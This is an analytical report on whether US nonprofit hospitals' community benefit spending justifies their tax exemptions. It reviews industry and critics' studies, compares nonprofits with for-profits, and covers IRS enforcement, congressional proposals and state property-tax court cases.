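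The industry's own study, by EY, estimates a much higher value for the exemption than the *JAMA* study by Plummer and colleagues does. Excluding donations, Plummer and colleagues value the federal exemption at about $13.8 billion for 2021, close to EY's figure for 2022. But EY's state and local figure is about twice theirs. EY does not break it down by tax, so the cause of the gap is hard to identify. One possible cause is sales tax, which EY estimates from operating and capital expenses, while Plummer and colleagues look only at medical supplies. Bias is an unlikely explanation, since a trade group defending the exemption would prefer a low number.

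EY counts $148.9 billion of benefits to weigh against the tax exemption. Charity care and losses on Medicaid and similar programmes make up $65.1 billion. Another $43.4 billion covers the rest of the Schedule H total, such as education, research and subsidised services. The last $40.4 billion comes from items that the IRS excludes from that total: Medicare shortfall, community building, and bad debt from patients who would probably have qualified for charity care.

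The association leads with the ratio of all these benefits to the federal exemptions alone, which is more than 11 to 1. This is a poor comparison because it leaves out three quarters of EY's estimate of the exemptions' value. Including state and local taxes lowers the ratio to 2.7, and counting only the $108.5 billion in benefits that the IRS accepts as community benefit lowers it further to 2.0. That is still a surplus of $54 billion, and it doesn't depend on Medicare. Anyone who thinks hospitals give back too little has to reject part of the IRS's definition too, or argue that many hospitals fall short despite the national surplus.

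### Studies that find a shortfall

The simplest alternative to the IRS's definition is to count only charity care. *The Estimated Value of Tax Exemption for Nonprofit Hospitals*, by the health policy research organisation KFF, valued the exemption at about $28 billion in 2020, when charity care came to about $16 billion. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget cites Johns Hopkins University researchers who found a similar gap in 2018 data. Charity care equalled 2.3% of nonprofit hospitals' operating expenses, while the exemption was worth 4.3%.

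Individual hospitals vary widely around the national averages. In KFF's results for 2020, as the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget reports them, the 9% of hospitals that gave the most charity care spent at least 7% of their operating expenses on it, while the 8% that gave the least spent 0.1%.

A broader definition of benefit can reverse the result within a single study. *Comparing the value of community benefit and Tax-Exemption in non-profit hospitals* (Zare, Eisenberg and Anderson, 2022) valued the exemptions of 1,472 hospitals from 2011 to 2018 at $18.0 billion. According to the Lown Institute's summary, the study subtracted what for-profit hospitals would typically spend, which left $5.6 billion of charity care and $29.4 billion of community benefit. Compared with the value of the exemptions, that is a $12.4 billion shortfall if only charity care counts and an $11.4 billion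 surplus if all community benefit counts.

Lown's own measure falls between those two. Lown calls the difference between the value of a hospital's tax exemption and its "meaningful" community spending a "fair share" deficit or surplus. The measure counts charity care, subsidised services, community health programmes, gifts to other groups and community building. It excludes Medicaid shortfall, education and research.

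The Congressional Research Service cites a study of 2021 data in which community benefits averaged 3.84% of hospital budgets, tax benefits averaged 5.9%, and 80% of hospitals gave back less than they received. The study is the Lown Institute's (2024) report on 2,425 hospitals, which gives the community benefit average as 3.87%. That average covers only the spending that Lown counts, so it is a poor measure of community benefit as the IRS defines it. The American Hospital Association reports a much broader total of 15.1% of expenses for 2022.

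The other qualification is that Lown applied the 5.9% as a flat threshold to every hospital, profitable or not, rather than calculating it from these hospitals' taxes. Fierce Healthcare's *80% of nonprofit hospitals' community investments lag their tax savings* traces the figure to earlier Johns Hopkins research. The Johns Hopkins studies in Lown's list use data from 2011 to 2018, and the top federal corporate tax rate was 35% until the end of 2017. The rate has been 21% since then, so 5.9% was probably too high for 2021.

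The Lown Institute's *Making the hospital tax exemption work for communities* (2025) estimated each tax separately for more than 1,800 hospitals in 20 states. The average exemption was 4.2% of expenses, and 54% of hospitals were in deficit, down from 80% in the 2024 report. Nearly all of this apparent improvement must have come from the new way of valuing the exemption. The choice of states does not explain it, because the 2024 report's state figures imply that about 82% of hospitals in the same 20 states were in deficit. The spending that Lown counts also fell slightly, to about 3.6% of expenses.

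The Lown Institute's latest report, published in November 2026, covers 3,037 hospitals (Scheetz, 2026, *Half of US nonprofit hospitals get more in tax breaks*). It uses data from fiscal year 2023 and finds that 52% of hospitals were in deficit, meaning they received more in tax exemptions than they gave back (Gunn, 2026, *Report Finds Nonprofit Hospitals Gain More in Tax Breaks Than They Give*). These hospitals received $27.5 billion in exemptions and gave back $12 billion, a gap of $15.5 billion (Lown Institute, *Hospital Fair Share Spending*).

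That gap leaves out the hospitals that gave back more than they received. The 2025 report's headline deficit was $11.5 billion a year, but across all the hospitals in the study, exemptions exceeded community spending by only about $3.4 billion. The larger number is the right one for a regulator who wants every hospital to earn its own exemption, while the smaller one is better for judging whether the public gets its money back overall.

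The Mayo Clinic has the largest deficit in the 2026 report, at $366 million. In MPR News' *Mayo Clinic lags behind other nonprofit hospitals on charity care, community spending* (2026), a Mayo spokesperson called the method "deeply flawed" because it leaves out Medicaid shortfall, research and education. Lown's president, Vikas Saini, answered that companies or federal grants often pay for research, so counting it would be double dipping. His objection is weak against the Schedule H figure, which already excludes research paid for by companies and subtracts grants earmarked for research.

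Saini also argues, more convincingly, that the local community should get the benefit of Mayo's exemption because it bears the cost, whereas research may help patients anywhere. But local people bear only part of the cost. In the *JAMA* study, federal tax breaks make up about 45% of the exemption, and taxpayers across the country pay for those. Research that helps patients nationwide seems a fair return on that part.

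One of Lown's arguments against counting Medicaid shortfall concerns accounting. Judith Garber, a policy analyst at Lown, told Gunn that hospitals already use the shortfall to justify higher prices for privately insured patients. If hospitals count the loss on Medicaid, Garber asked, shouldn't they also subtract what they collect above cost from private insurers? A hospital could reply that private patients' money also has to cover charity care, which nobody proposes to stop counting. But Garber is right that Schedule H records losses on Medicaid patients but not profits on privately insured ones.

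### Who paid for the studies

The American Hospital Association commissioned EY's study. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, supported Lown's 2025 report. Lown's online summary of the 2026 report does not name a funder. Arnold Ventures is also a partner, with West Health, in the project that produced the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's paper, which argues for reforming or repealing the exemption. Two of the three *JAMA* authors also wrote the Indiana property tax study, with support from Arnold Ventures, the Paragon Health Institute and PatientRightsAdvocate.org.

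The funders' interests are easier to see in what each study counts as a benefit than in its estimate of the exemption, since the highest estimate comes from the hospitals' side. The association's study counts every loss that a hospital reports on Schedule H, while Lown's leaves out the largest of those losses.

The critics' studies are also not fully independent of one another. Most rely on the same Medicare cost reports and tax returns, and several share authors. MPR News quoted Gerard Anderson of Johns Hopkins, who called Lown's ranking reliable and transparent. Anderson co-wrote the Zare study, and Lown thanks him in its 2025 report for advice on the report's methods.

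### One hospital under five definitions

A hypothetical hospital with a tax exemption worth $25 million a year illustrates the disagreement. It spends $10 million on charity care, $2 million on community health programmes, and $8 million on education and research. It also loses $20 million on Medicaid patients and $25 million on Medicare patients. The table adds these items one at a time.

| What counts as benefit | Total benefit | Benefit minus exemption |
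|---|---|---|
| Charity care only | $10 million | −$15 million |
| Adding community health | $12 million | −$13 million |
| Adding education and research | $20 million | −$5 million |
| Adding Medicaid shortfall (the Schedule H total) | $40 million | +$15 million |
| Adding Medicare shortfall | $65 million | +$40 million |

KFF's comparison used the definition in the first row. Lown would put the hospital in the second row, since it has no subsidised services or gifts to report. The American Hospital Association would use the last row. The three could agree on every figure in the hospital's accounts and still disagree about whether it had earned its exemption.

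This hospital passes when the Medicaid shortfall counts as community benefit and fails when it doesn't, whether or not education and research count. *Evaluation of Unreimbursed Medicaid Costs Among Nonprofit and For-Profit US Hospitals* (Bai, Zare and Hyman, 2022) puts the shortfall at 44% of the community benefit that real hospitals report, and Lown puts it at nearly half. Subtracting about that share from EY's $108.5 billion would leave between $54 billion and $61 billion. EY values the exemption at $54.4 billion, so the large national surplus would shrink to almost nothing, or to a few billion dollars.

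Whether the hospital passes depends more on how benefit is defined than on how the exemption is valued. EY's national estimate of the exemption's value is about 45% higher than the one in *JAMA*. If the hospital's exemption were also worth 45% more, or about $36 million, the hospital would still pass on the Schedule H total. On charity care alone, it would fail unless the exemption were actually worth less than $10 million.

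But valuation can decide the result when the benefit and the exemption are close. In the third row, the hospital would break even if its exemption were worth $20 million instead of $25 million. In Lown's reports, a better estimate of the exemption moved more than a quarter of hospitals from deficit to surplus, because the spending that Lown counts is, on average, not far below the exemption.

Congress could choose a definition, but much would depend on the details. The Congressional Research Service describes one bill, H.R. 3019, that would require hospitals to spend at least the value of their exemptions on approved purposes. These include charity care, education, research and, for up to half the value of the exemption, improvements to the hospital's own facilities. The hypothetical hospital spends $18 million on the first three, so it could meet the requirement by spending another $7 million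 on its buildings.

### What a ledger can settle

The Lown Institute's review of earlier research found no study, whatever its method, in which charity care alone covered the exemption nationally. In all the studies it lists that counted community benefit broadly, the benefit exceeded the exemption nationally. Hospital associations therefore can't defend the exemption as payment for free care, nor can critics claim that it exceeds everything hospitals report to the IRS.

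Comparing the tax exemption with the benefit can also identify hospitals that deserve a closer look. A hospital that falls short even when its Medicaid losses count as benefit would probably still fall short under a different definition. A single year's results need some caution, though, because they can change sharply. NewYork-Presbyterian and Stanford had some of the largest surpluses in Lown's figures for 2020, when they reported heavy spending related to COVID-19. A year later they had some of the largest deficits.

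Which definition of benefit to use depends on what the exemption is for. If its purpose is to get free care to people who can't afford it, charity care is the right measure, and most hospitals provide less of it than their exemption is worth. If its purpose is to support medical care, training and research more generally, the Schedule H total is a better measure, and hospitals as a group provide at least as much as their exemption is worth. The IRS's 1969 ruling is closer to the broader purpose but doesn't specify how much benefit a hospital must provide.

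Even with an agreed definition of benefit, a ledger would not measure how much benefit the exemption adds. If the hypothetical hospital would have provided $9 million of charity care as a taxpaying business, the exemption added $1 million, but the ledger would still show $10 million.

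## Comparing nonprofit hospitals with for-profit ones

For-profit hospitals pay tax and still provide some charity care and bear some Medicaid shortfall, so the better test of the exemption may be how much more benefit nonprofits provide than for-profits. In Newswise's *Study suggests misalignment between tax subsidies for nonprofit hospitals*, Ge Bai of Johns Hopkins, a co-author of the *JAMA* estimate, said that nonprofits disappoint taxpayers "when they do no more to help Medicaid patients than for-profit hospitals". Jason Smith, who chairs the House Ways and Means Committee, said in Bloomberg Tax's *Ways and Means Chair Hits Hospital Tax-Exempt Status* (2026) that nonprofit hospitals "rarely act much different" from for-profit ones.

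The hypothetical hospital with a $25 million exemption provided $40 million of community benefit, as Schedule H defines it. Suppose a comparable for-profit hospital would bear $7 million of charity care and $15 million of Medicaid shortfall, and would provide no other community benefit.

| | Nonprofit | Comparable for-profit | Increment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity care | $10 million | $7 million | $3 million |
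| Medicaid shortfall | $20 million | $15 million | $5 million |
| Education and research | $8 million | $0 | $8 million |
| Community health | $2 million | $0 | $2 million |
| Total | $40 million | $22 million | $18 million |

The hospital's $15 million surplus becomes a $7 million shortfall. It would still earn its exemption if the for-profit hospital's total, in the middle column, were $15 million or less, so the result depends on that figure. Nobody can observe it directly, because a hospital can't be taxed and exempt at once, so researchers have to estimate it from other hospitals.

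### An estimate for 2012

*Comparing the Value of Nonprofit Hospitals' Tax Exemption to Their Community Benefits* (Herring, Gaskin and colleagues, 2018) linked tax returns, Medicare cost reports and the American Hospital Association's annual survey for 1,648 nonprofit hospitals. For-profit hospitals don't file Schedule H, so the study used the Medicare cost reports of 1,317 for-profit hospitals as its baseline.

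In those reports, charity care averaged 2.74% of expenses at nonprofits and 0.60% at for-profits, a difference equal to 78% of the nonprofit figure. Herring and colleagues therefore treated 78% of the charity care on the nonprofits' tax returns as incremental, which lowered the average counted from 2.15% of expenses to 1.68%. The same method lowered the Medicaid shortfall counted from 2.97% to 1.79%.

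Across all categories, nonprofits' community benefit averaged 7.6% of expenses, and the increment over what for-profits provide averaged 5.7%. The tax exemption averaged 5.9%, so the average increment roughly matched it. But hospitals varied a lot. The increment exceeded the exemption at 62% of them, and at only 20% when counting just incremental charity care. Herring and colleagues found no strong correlation between a hospital's tax savings and the community benefit it provided, and called the exemption "a rather blunt instrument".

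The hospitals look better in dollars than in percentages. The increment averaged $19.2 million per hospital, compared with $11.3 million for the exemption. Large hospitals dominate these averages, whereas the percentages give every hospital equal weight. Taxpayers may have got good value overall in 2012 even though the increment was smaller than the exemption at more than a third of hospitals.

The baseline has serious gaps. Medicare reports contain no comparable data on subsidised services, community health programmes or donations, so Herring and colleagues extrapolated from the other categories. These three make up over a quarter of the increment. In the published averages, Herring and colleagues treat about 91% of spending on them as incremental, compared with about 70% in the categories that had data, and do not explain the difference.

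The method also mixes two sources that may not agree. Gaskin, Herring and colleagues (2019) found that only 10% of hospitals reported an amount of charity care to Medicare that was within 20% of the amount they reported to the IRS. This is hard to reconcile with Zare and Anderson's finding, in *Beyond the Bottom Line*, that the differences are mostly minor, especially since both also worked on the 2019 study.

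Herring and colleagues also doubt that Medicaid shortfall is a real sacrifice. Hospitals calculate it from average costs, which include a share of the cost of buildings and equipment they would pay for anyway. Suppose Medicaid pays $9,000 for a stay with an average cost of $10,000, but the patient adds only $6,000 to the hospital's spending. The tax return shows a $1,000 loss, yet the hospital is $3,000 better off than it would be with an empty bed. Herring and colleagues suspect that Medicaid usually covers the added cost, since hospitals choose to accept Medicaid patients.

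The estimate assumes a federal income tax rate of 33%. At today's 21%, the average exemption would have been about 5.1% of expenses, which is less than the increment. However, millions of people gained insurance starting in 2014, and Herring and colleagues expected this to reduce charity care, so that fewer hospitals would pass.

### Studies in which for-profits give as much or more

Early comparisons generally favoured nonprofits. UCSF (2015) reported on a study of hospitals in California, which at the time required for-profits to disclose their charity care. Charity care averaged 1.9% of operating costs at 200 nonprofit hospitals and 1.4% at 64 for-profit ones.

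Bai, Zare and colleagues (2021), in *Charity care in government, nonprofit, and for-profit hospitals*, found the reverse in national data for 2018. Together, the 930 for-profit hospitals spent $3.80 of every $100 on charity care, the 2,709 nonprofits spent $2.30, and government hospitals spent $4.10. In a similar study of Medicaid shortfall, Bai and colleagues found almost no difference in 2019.

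| Study and year of data | Measure, as a share of expenses | Nonprofit | For-profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herring and colleagues, 2012 | Charity care | 2.74% | 0.60% |
| Bai and colleagues, 2018 | Charity care | 2.3% | 3.8% |
| Herring and colleagues, 2012 | Medicaid shortfall | 3.28% | 1.38% |
| Bai and colleagues, 2019 | Medicaid shortfall | 2.51% | 2.53% |

All four rows come from Medicare cost reports. For-profit hospitals are unlikely to have become six times as generous in six years, when more of their patients were gaining insurance. Part of the change probably comes from the method of calculation, because Herring and colleagues averaged percentages while Bai and colleagues pooled dollars, which gives more weight to hospitals that spend more. MedCity News reports that 43% of for-profits in the 2018 data spent less than $1 per $100 on charity care, compared with 36% of nonprofits. A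 minority of for-profit hospitals must therefore account for much of the high total.

How hospitals label their spending may also affect the comparison. Don McCanne, a doctor who commented on the study by Bai and colleagues, noted that others have questioned whether for-profit hospitals record bad debt or routine discounts as charity care.

The result also depends on hospital size. The Lown Institute's *Are nonprofit hospitals contributing their fair share of financial assistance?* summarises a 2020 study that found no significant difference on average between nonprofits and for-profits. The Congressional Research Service gives figures by size from what appears to be the same study. Among small hospitals, nonprofits spent 3.1% of expenses on charity care and for-profits spent 1.8%. Among large hospitals, nonprofits spent 2.6% and for-profits spent 3.7%.

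Bai (2025), in *Testimony for the Record*, told Congress that nonprofits as a group "fall short of for-profit hospitals" on both charity care and Medicaid. The Medicaid difference is only 0.02 percentage points, so "fall short" overstates it. But nearly equal results are still awkward for the nonprofits, because only they receive the tax exemption.

The two baselines give opposite results for the hypothetical nonprofit hospital. With the ratios from 2012, a comparable for-profit would bear about $2 million of charity care and $8 million of Medicaid shortfall. The increment would be about $29 million, and the nonprofit would pass. With the later ratios, the for-profit would bear at least as much of both as the nonprofit does. The increment would be at most the $10 million the nonprofit spends on education, research and community health, and the nonprofit would fail.

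### Location, patients and services

National totals compare hospitals in different places. In Texas, Bai and colleagues found that the Medicaid shortfall was 1.36% of expenses at for-profits and 0.13% at nonprofits. In Oregon, it was 1.34% at for-profits and 4.83% at nonprofits. The national figures for the two types are about equal because state gaps like these offset each other. For-profits had the larger shortfall, as a share of expenses, in 23 of the 45 states that have both types.

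Comparing hospitals in the same area removes some of this problem and makes nonprofits look better. According to Bai, nonprofits provided less charity care than for-profits "more than 30% of the time" in regional markets that had nonprofit, for-profit and government hospitals. If the true figure is a little over 30%, nonprofits provided at least as much charity care as for-profits in nearly 70% of those markets. Much of the national gap would then reflect where for-profit hospitals are, though the data still give little sign of a large nonprofit advantage.

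Whether researchers should adjust for location may depend on why a hospital is where it is. In *Testimony of Jill R. Horwitz* (2025), Horwitz, a law professor at Northwestern, cites research that nonprofits are less likely than for-profits to be in wealthy, well-insured areas. If a hospital stays in a poor district because of its mission, adjusting for location removes a real benefit from the comparison. But some hospitals may be there only because a religious order bought the land in 1900, and without the adjustment, the tax exemption gets credit for a location it didn't cause. Horwitz also notes that the most rural regions have extremely few for-profit hospitals. Without a nonprofit, such a region might have no hospital at all, in which case nearly everything the nonprofit does is incremental.

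Nonprofit and for-profit hospitals also treat different patients. *Uncompensated care provided by for-profit, not-for-profit, and government owned hospitals* examined patients admitted with three common diagnoses and found similar levels of uncompensated care at nonprofits and for-profits after adjusting for local conditions and patients' characteristics.

The best evidence of a difference is in the services hospitals offer. Horwitz and Nichols compared hospitals of similar size that served similar populations. Nonprofits were 6.2 percentage points more likely than for-profits to offer unprofitable services, such as psychiatric emergency care, and 4.2 points less likely to offer profitable ones, such as heart surgery. Horwitz argues that uninsured patients disproportionately need the unprofitable services. A comparison within three common diagnoses would miss this difference in services,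 because a hospital without a psychiatric emergency service never admits those patients. The incremental estimate for 2012 also captures it poorly, because subsidised services are the largest category for which the researchers had no for-profit data.

Some differences between nonprofit and for-profit hospitals don't appear in spending totals. *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals*, a 2026 study, found that 71% of nurses at for-profit hospitals said their staffing levels were unsafe, compared with 54% at nonprofits. Better staffing would help every patient, but Schedule H has no line for reporting it.

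### Hospitals that changed ownership

Comparing the same hospital before and after a change of ownership holds its location and building constant. Thorpe and colleagues tracked 431 conversions to for-profit status between 1991 and 1998, according to KFF Health News' *Uncompensated Care Declines when Not-for-Profit Hospitals Convert to For-Profit*. At former nonprofits, uncompensated care, which includes bad debt, fell from 5.3% of expenses to 4.7%, a drop of about $400,000 per hospital. At former public hospitals, it fell from 5.2% to 2.5%.

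A simple before-and-after comparison can mislead, because hospitals often convert when they are in financial trouble. *A Statistical Analysis of the Impact of Nonprofit Hospital Conversions on Hospitals* (Hadley, Gray and Collins, 2001) compared 105 converting hospitals with 278 nonprofits that had seemed likely to convert but did not. In the five years after conversion, Medicaid admissions grew about 11 percentage points a year more slowly at the converted hospitals. But the gap was already about 10 points a year in the three years before conversion, so conversion may not have caused it. Most other measures showed almost no difference.

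Two problems weaken that result. Only 32% of the comparison hospitals had an emergency department, compared with 72% of the converting hospitals, so the groups were poorly matched on a service that matters greatly to uninsured patients. The underlying records were also unreliable. Hadley and colleagues found that 29 of the 137 conversions in the hospital association's survey were not nonprofit conversions, and another 44 were recorded with the wrong year.

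Studies of patients' health have had conflicting results. Picone, Chou and Sloan, in *Are for-profit hospital conversions harmful to patients and to Medicare?*, found that deaths rose and staffing fell in the first one to two years after a hospital became for-profit, and that the decline in quality was much smaller later. Joynt, Orav and Jha studied 237 conversions from 2003 to 2007. In AJMC's *Financial Clinical Outcomes for Hospitals Converting to For Profit Status*, Jha called the focus on ownership "a distraction" from improving care.

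*Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders* (Herpfer, Lin and Maturana, 2024) uses differences in state law to try to separate the effect of for-profit status from the effect of earlier financial trouble. It scores each state from 0 to 3, with one point each for requiring the attorney general's approval, another agency's approval and a certificate of need. Hospitals in states with higher scores converted to for-profit status less often. The laws can help separate the two effects because a change in the law has little to do with any one hospital's finances.

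The working paper by Herpfer and colleagues covers 5,064 hospitals from 1991 to 2019, of which 509 converted. It finds that for-profit status reduces emergency spending, Medicaid patient days and social work services. Reductions are plausible and fit Horwitz's findings, but the estimated size is not credible. In the paper's estimate, a rise of one standard deviation in the likelihood of being for-profit cuts emergency spending by $55,000 per bed, but average spending is only about $40,000 per bed. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no variable can't exceed one half, so a full switch to for-profit status would be at least two standard deviations and would imply a cut of at least $110,000. The researchers suggest that the effect is large because it reflects hospitals in severe financial trouble. Even so, the estimate is better evidence that conversion reduces these services than of the size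 of the reduction.

Many of the hospitals also acquired a parent company when they converted and lost their tax exemption. Before converting, 57% were independent, but only 17% were afterwards. State conditions on conversions can also obscure the effect of the change. According to *Considerations for state-imposed conditions on healthcare provider transactions*, California, Massachusetts and at least six other states have used their power to approve hospital deals to protect charity care and community benefits. A converted hospital that keeps treating poor patients may be doing so because the state required it.

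### Hospitals influence their neighbours

These comparisons all use for-profit hospitals to estimate what would happen without the tax exemption, but hospitals in the same area affect one another. Horwitz reports that nonprofits are less likely to offer unprofitable services where for-profits have a larger share of admissions. In those markets, the two types look alike partly because competition has changed the nonprofits, so comparing them there understates what a nonprofit would do elsewhere.

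One explanation is that competition leaves nonprofits with no spare money for charity. If so, nonprofits with less competition should give more. Capps, Carlton and David tested this with California data from 2001 to 2007 and found little support for it.

For-profits also respond to nonprofits. Clement, White and Valdmanis (2002), in *Charity care*, found that for-profit hospitals in California gave less charity care where nonprofits gave more. A likely reason is that poor patients go to the hospital that will take them. Herpfer and colleagues found a shift in the other direction, with emergency visits and costs rising at nonprofits near a hospital that converted. However, Hadley and colleagues found no clear change in emergency visits at neighbouring hospitals. If nonprofits withdrew some of their charity care, nearby for-profits might provide part of it. In that case the for-profit baseline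 is too low, and the public would lose less than the measured increment if the exemption ended.

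## What audits, courts and state spending rules found and changed

Regulators and judges have to rule on individual hospitals even though researchers haven't agreed on a baseline. The IRS has almost never penalised a hospital for providing too little community benefit. State courts have been tougher, usually in property tax disputes, and a few states require hospitals to spend a minimum amount on community benefit.

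### The Government Accountability Office's 2020 review

The Affordable Care Act requires the IRS to review each exempt hospital's community benefit activities at least once every three years. GAO's *Tax Administration* (2020) reports an 18-month audit of how the IRS conducted these reviews. Auditors read IRS procedures, interviewed officials and outside groups, and analysed Schedule H data for tax years up to 2016.

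An IRS agent carries out each review without contacting the hospital, using the hospital's tax return, Medicare data and websites. If the agent can't verify that the hospital complies, the IRS may open an audit, in which an examiner can ask for more information. From fiscal year 2015 to 2019, the IRS completed more than 4,700 reviews and referred almost 1,000 hospitals for audit over possible violations of the 2010 law.

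The IRS could not tell GAO whether any of those referrals concerned community benefit. Its case system had codes for the section 501(r) duties, such as having a financial assistance policy, but none for the community benefit standard. Officials said an agent worried about community benefit would probably have used a code for other issues. From 2016 to 2019, agents referred fewer than ten cases a year for issues outside the 2010 law, so at most a few dozen referrals in those four years concerned community benefit, which is supposed to justify the tax exemption.

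GAO also looked for hospitals that the reviews should have caught and found 30 that reported no community benefit spending in 2016, down from 48 in 2014. Some had left that part of the form blank, so they may have spent money without reporting it.

GAO also gave the IRS a slightly longer list of 37 hospitals that had reported zero or negative community benefit spending. The IRS had referred 21 of them for an audit or a lighter check, each because of a possible problem with its financial assistance policy or needs assessment. It had not referred the other 16 because they met the section 501(r) requirements. IRS officials agreed that little or no community benefit spending would suggest a hospital was breaking the rules, yet a hospital could report none and pass the review. They also told GAO that the IRS had not revoked any hospital's exemption for insufficient community benefit in the previous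 ten years.

The IRS did much more to enforce the section 501(r) duties. From fiscal year 2015 to 2018 it issued more than 300 written advisories and charged 40 hospitals an excise tax. The share of hospitals reporting that they met the financial assistance policy requirement rose from 16% in 2014 to 62% in 2016. Enforcement may not explain the whole increase, because hospitals reported their own compliance and the final regulations applied only to tax years after 29 December 2015. But an agent can check whether a hospital has a written policy, which is not possible for whether it provides enough community benefit, because the law doesn't define that term.

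GAO made one recommendation to Congress and four to the IRS. GAO has tracked what became of them.

| Recommendation | Outcome by early 2025 |
|---|---|
| Congress should consider specifying what counts as sufficient community benefit | No legislation |
| The IRS should make community benefit clearer on Schedule H | Minor changes to the instructions, none to the form |
| The IRS should assess the case for hospital-by-hospital reporting | Assessed and rejected, because the exemption belongs to the whole organisation |
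| The IRS should document how it identifies hospitals at risk of falling short | New guidance for reviewers in 2021 |
| The IRS should create an audit code for community benefit | Code created in May 2021 |

### A shorter review with fewer referrals

Referrals almost stopped after the new guidance and audit code, which should have made it easier to pursue hospitals that provided little benefit. According to TIGTA's *Vague and Outdated Guidance Creates Challenges for Tax-Exempt Hospital Oversight* (2025), the IRS decided in April 2022 to limit its reviews to the community benefit standard, and it cut the number of questions from 207 to 17. For example, agents stopped checking whether hospitals had assessed local health needs. The average review time fell from 7.5 hours in fiscal year 2021 to 3.8 hours in 2024.

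TIGTA's *Statistical Trends of the Tax Exempt and Government Entities Division* (2026) reports that the IRS reviewed 1,219 hospitals in fiscal year 2022 and referred 64 for audit. The next year, with the shorter list of questions, it reviewed 877 and referred none. A likely reason is that agents had been finding breaches of specific duties, most of which the shorter review no longer covered. TIGTA also notes that hospitals have become more familiar with the requirements and that compliance is improving, but gradual improvement is unlikely to explain such a sudden drop.

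The IRS still checks financial assistance policies. If the policy is the only problem, the IRS refers the hospital for a compliance check, which is less thorough than an audit. It completed 64 of these checks in fiscal year 2023, and the hospital agreed to correct something in 78% of them, for instance by adding eligibility criteria to its policy. In fiscal year 2024 it completed 75, and the hospital agreed to a correction in 85%.

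Full audits led to changes less often. TIGTA reported in 2025 that examiners completed nine audits arising from the reviews in fiscal year 2024 and closed six of them without change. But its 2026 report lists seven audits for the same year, with 86% closed without change.

The IRS also left some hospitals off its review list. TIGTA compared the list of 2,645 hospitals due for review in fiscal years 2022 to 2024 with Schedule H filings and found 142 more that belonged on it. The IRS had overlooked 73 of them because it relied on a code in its database instead of checking who had filed Schedule H. Another 56 were new hospitals that it would have found if it had updated the list every year. The IRS has since changed how it compiles the list.

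### The audits announced in 2024

In June 2024, an IRS official said the agency intended to open 35 hospital audits that fiscal year, according to Bloomberg Law's *IRS Plans More Nonprofit Hospital Audits as Scrutiny Heats Up* (2024). This was a change for the IRS, which had not historically pursued hospitals over community benefit. Members of Congress had been pressing for it. In August 2023, four senators asked the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) to investigate, and in April 2024, nine members of Congress asked the IRS in writing for more audits and stronger rules.

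Accounts of the audits' purpose differ. *The State of Charity Care in the United States*, a note in the *Texas Law Review*, cites a source saying that the audits targeted hospitals that had reported low community benefit spending. TIGTA describes what are probably the same audits as a search for hospitals at risk of violating section 501(r). Such violations would be much easier for an examiner to prove than insufficient community benefit. By November 2024, the IRS had selected 45 hospitals and started 36 audits but had not finished any.

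Two years after the announcement, the public still has no results. TIGTA's August 2026 report describes the hospital audits as work in progress at the end of fiscal year 2025 and redacts the number that the IRS closed that year. The division responsible for the audits has since lost 723 people, about 32% of its staff, through federal workforce cuts.

Hospitals have rarely lost their exemption for failing to meet even the clearer section 501(r) duties. The *Texas Law Review* note counts fewer than five revocations, all of government hospitals that had a separate right to exclude their income from federal tax. The hospital in the most recent case had asked to give up its charitable status, according to EY's *IRS revokes tax-exempt status of government hospital organization* (2025). EY says the hospitals in the earlier cases had done the same, presumably to avoid these duties.

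### Proposals and hearings in Congress

Congress could solve part of the problem by setting a minimum, and it has come close. In 2007, according to the *Texas Law Review* note, the Senate Finance Committee recommended that hospitals provide charity care and community benefits worth at least 5% of their operating expenses or revenue, whichever was greater. In 2009, the committee planned to include a 5% minimum for charity care in its health reform proposal, but dropped it after hospitals objected. The IRS set no threshold in its 1956 ruling, but the agency later told individual taxpayers in private letters that a hospital giving free care to fewer than 5% of its patients would not qualify for tax exemption.

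On 16 September 2025, two subcommittees of the House Ways and Means Committee held a hearing on where exempt hospitals spend their money. The American Hospital Association argued in its statement that courts had rejected attempts to tie nonprofit status to "narrow quantitative thresholds". It cited decisions from Kansas in 1925, Texas in 1940 and Virginia in 1965. These decisions are weak support for the current standard because all three came before 1969, when the IRS stopped requiring charity care. Texas has since passed a law that sets such a threshold.

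Congress has so far pursued more disclosure rather than a minimum level of community benefit spending. An early draft of the reporting bill, H.R. 9504, included a calculation of the taxes a hospital would owe if it were a for-profit business. A later version omitted the calculation, a change the American Hospital Association welcomed as a step towards a lighter burden. The calculation would have given the public an official figure to compare with the community benefit total, instead of researchers' competing estimates.

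### Property tax cases in state courts

State courts have been more willing than the IRS to take away an exemption. The best-known case is *Provena Covenant Medical Center v. Department of Revenue*, which the Illinois Supreme Court decided in 2010. The hospital, in Urbana, wanted a property tax exemption for 2002 worth about $1.1 million. That year it reduced the bills of 302 patients under its charity care policy, out of about 110,000 admissions. The care it gave away cost $831,724, or 0.7% of its revenue.

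Illinois law required the hospital to show both that its owner was a charitable institution and that it used the property exclusively for charitable purposes. The court upheld the denial of the exemption. The lead opinion noted that the charity care was worth less than the tax at stake. It also did not count losses on Medicare and Medicaid patients as charity, because the hospital had chosen to join those programmes and was paid by them. Two of the five justices who took part objected to requiring a particular amount of charity, which they thought the legislature should decide.

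*AHS Hospital Corp. v. Town of Morristown*, a 2015 New Jersey Tax Court decision often cited alongside *Provena*, was about profit. New Jersey's test required the hospital's owner to be organised for an exempt purpose, to use the property for that purpose, and not to operate it for profit. The judge found that Morristown Medical Center failed the last requirement because private doctors earned profits throughout the building and the hospital's finances were entangled with those of affiliated for-profit companies. He denied the exemption for almost the whole site for 2006 to 2008. The hospital later settled with the town for $15.5 million and agreed to pay tax on part of its property.

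The judge wrote that if other nonprofit hospitals worked the same way, they were essentially "legal fictions" for property tax purposes. Many New Jersey towns then challenged their own hospitals' exemptions. In 2021, the state legislature restored the exemption for hospitals with for-profit providers on site but required them to pay $3 a day for each licensed bed. A hospital with 500 beds would pay about $550,000 a year, regardless of how much charity care it gave.

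Pennsylvania's courts use a five-part test from a 1985 case. An organisation must advance a charitable purpose, give away a substantial portion of its services, benefit people who are legitimate subjects of charity, relieve the government of some of its burden, and operate entirely free of a private profit motive. In February 2023, the state's Commonwealth Court, an appeals court, ruled against property tax exemptions for four hospitals that Tower Health, a nonprofit system, had bought from a for-profit chain in 2017. As in Morristown, profit was central to the result. The court was troubled by executive bonuses tied to financial performance and by the large fees the hospitals paid their parent company.

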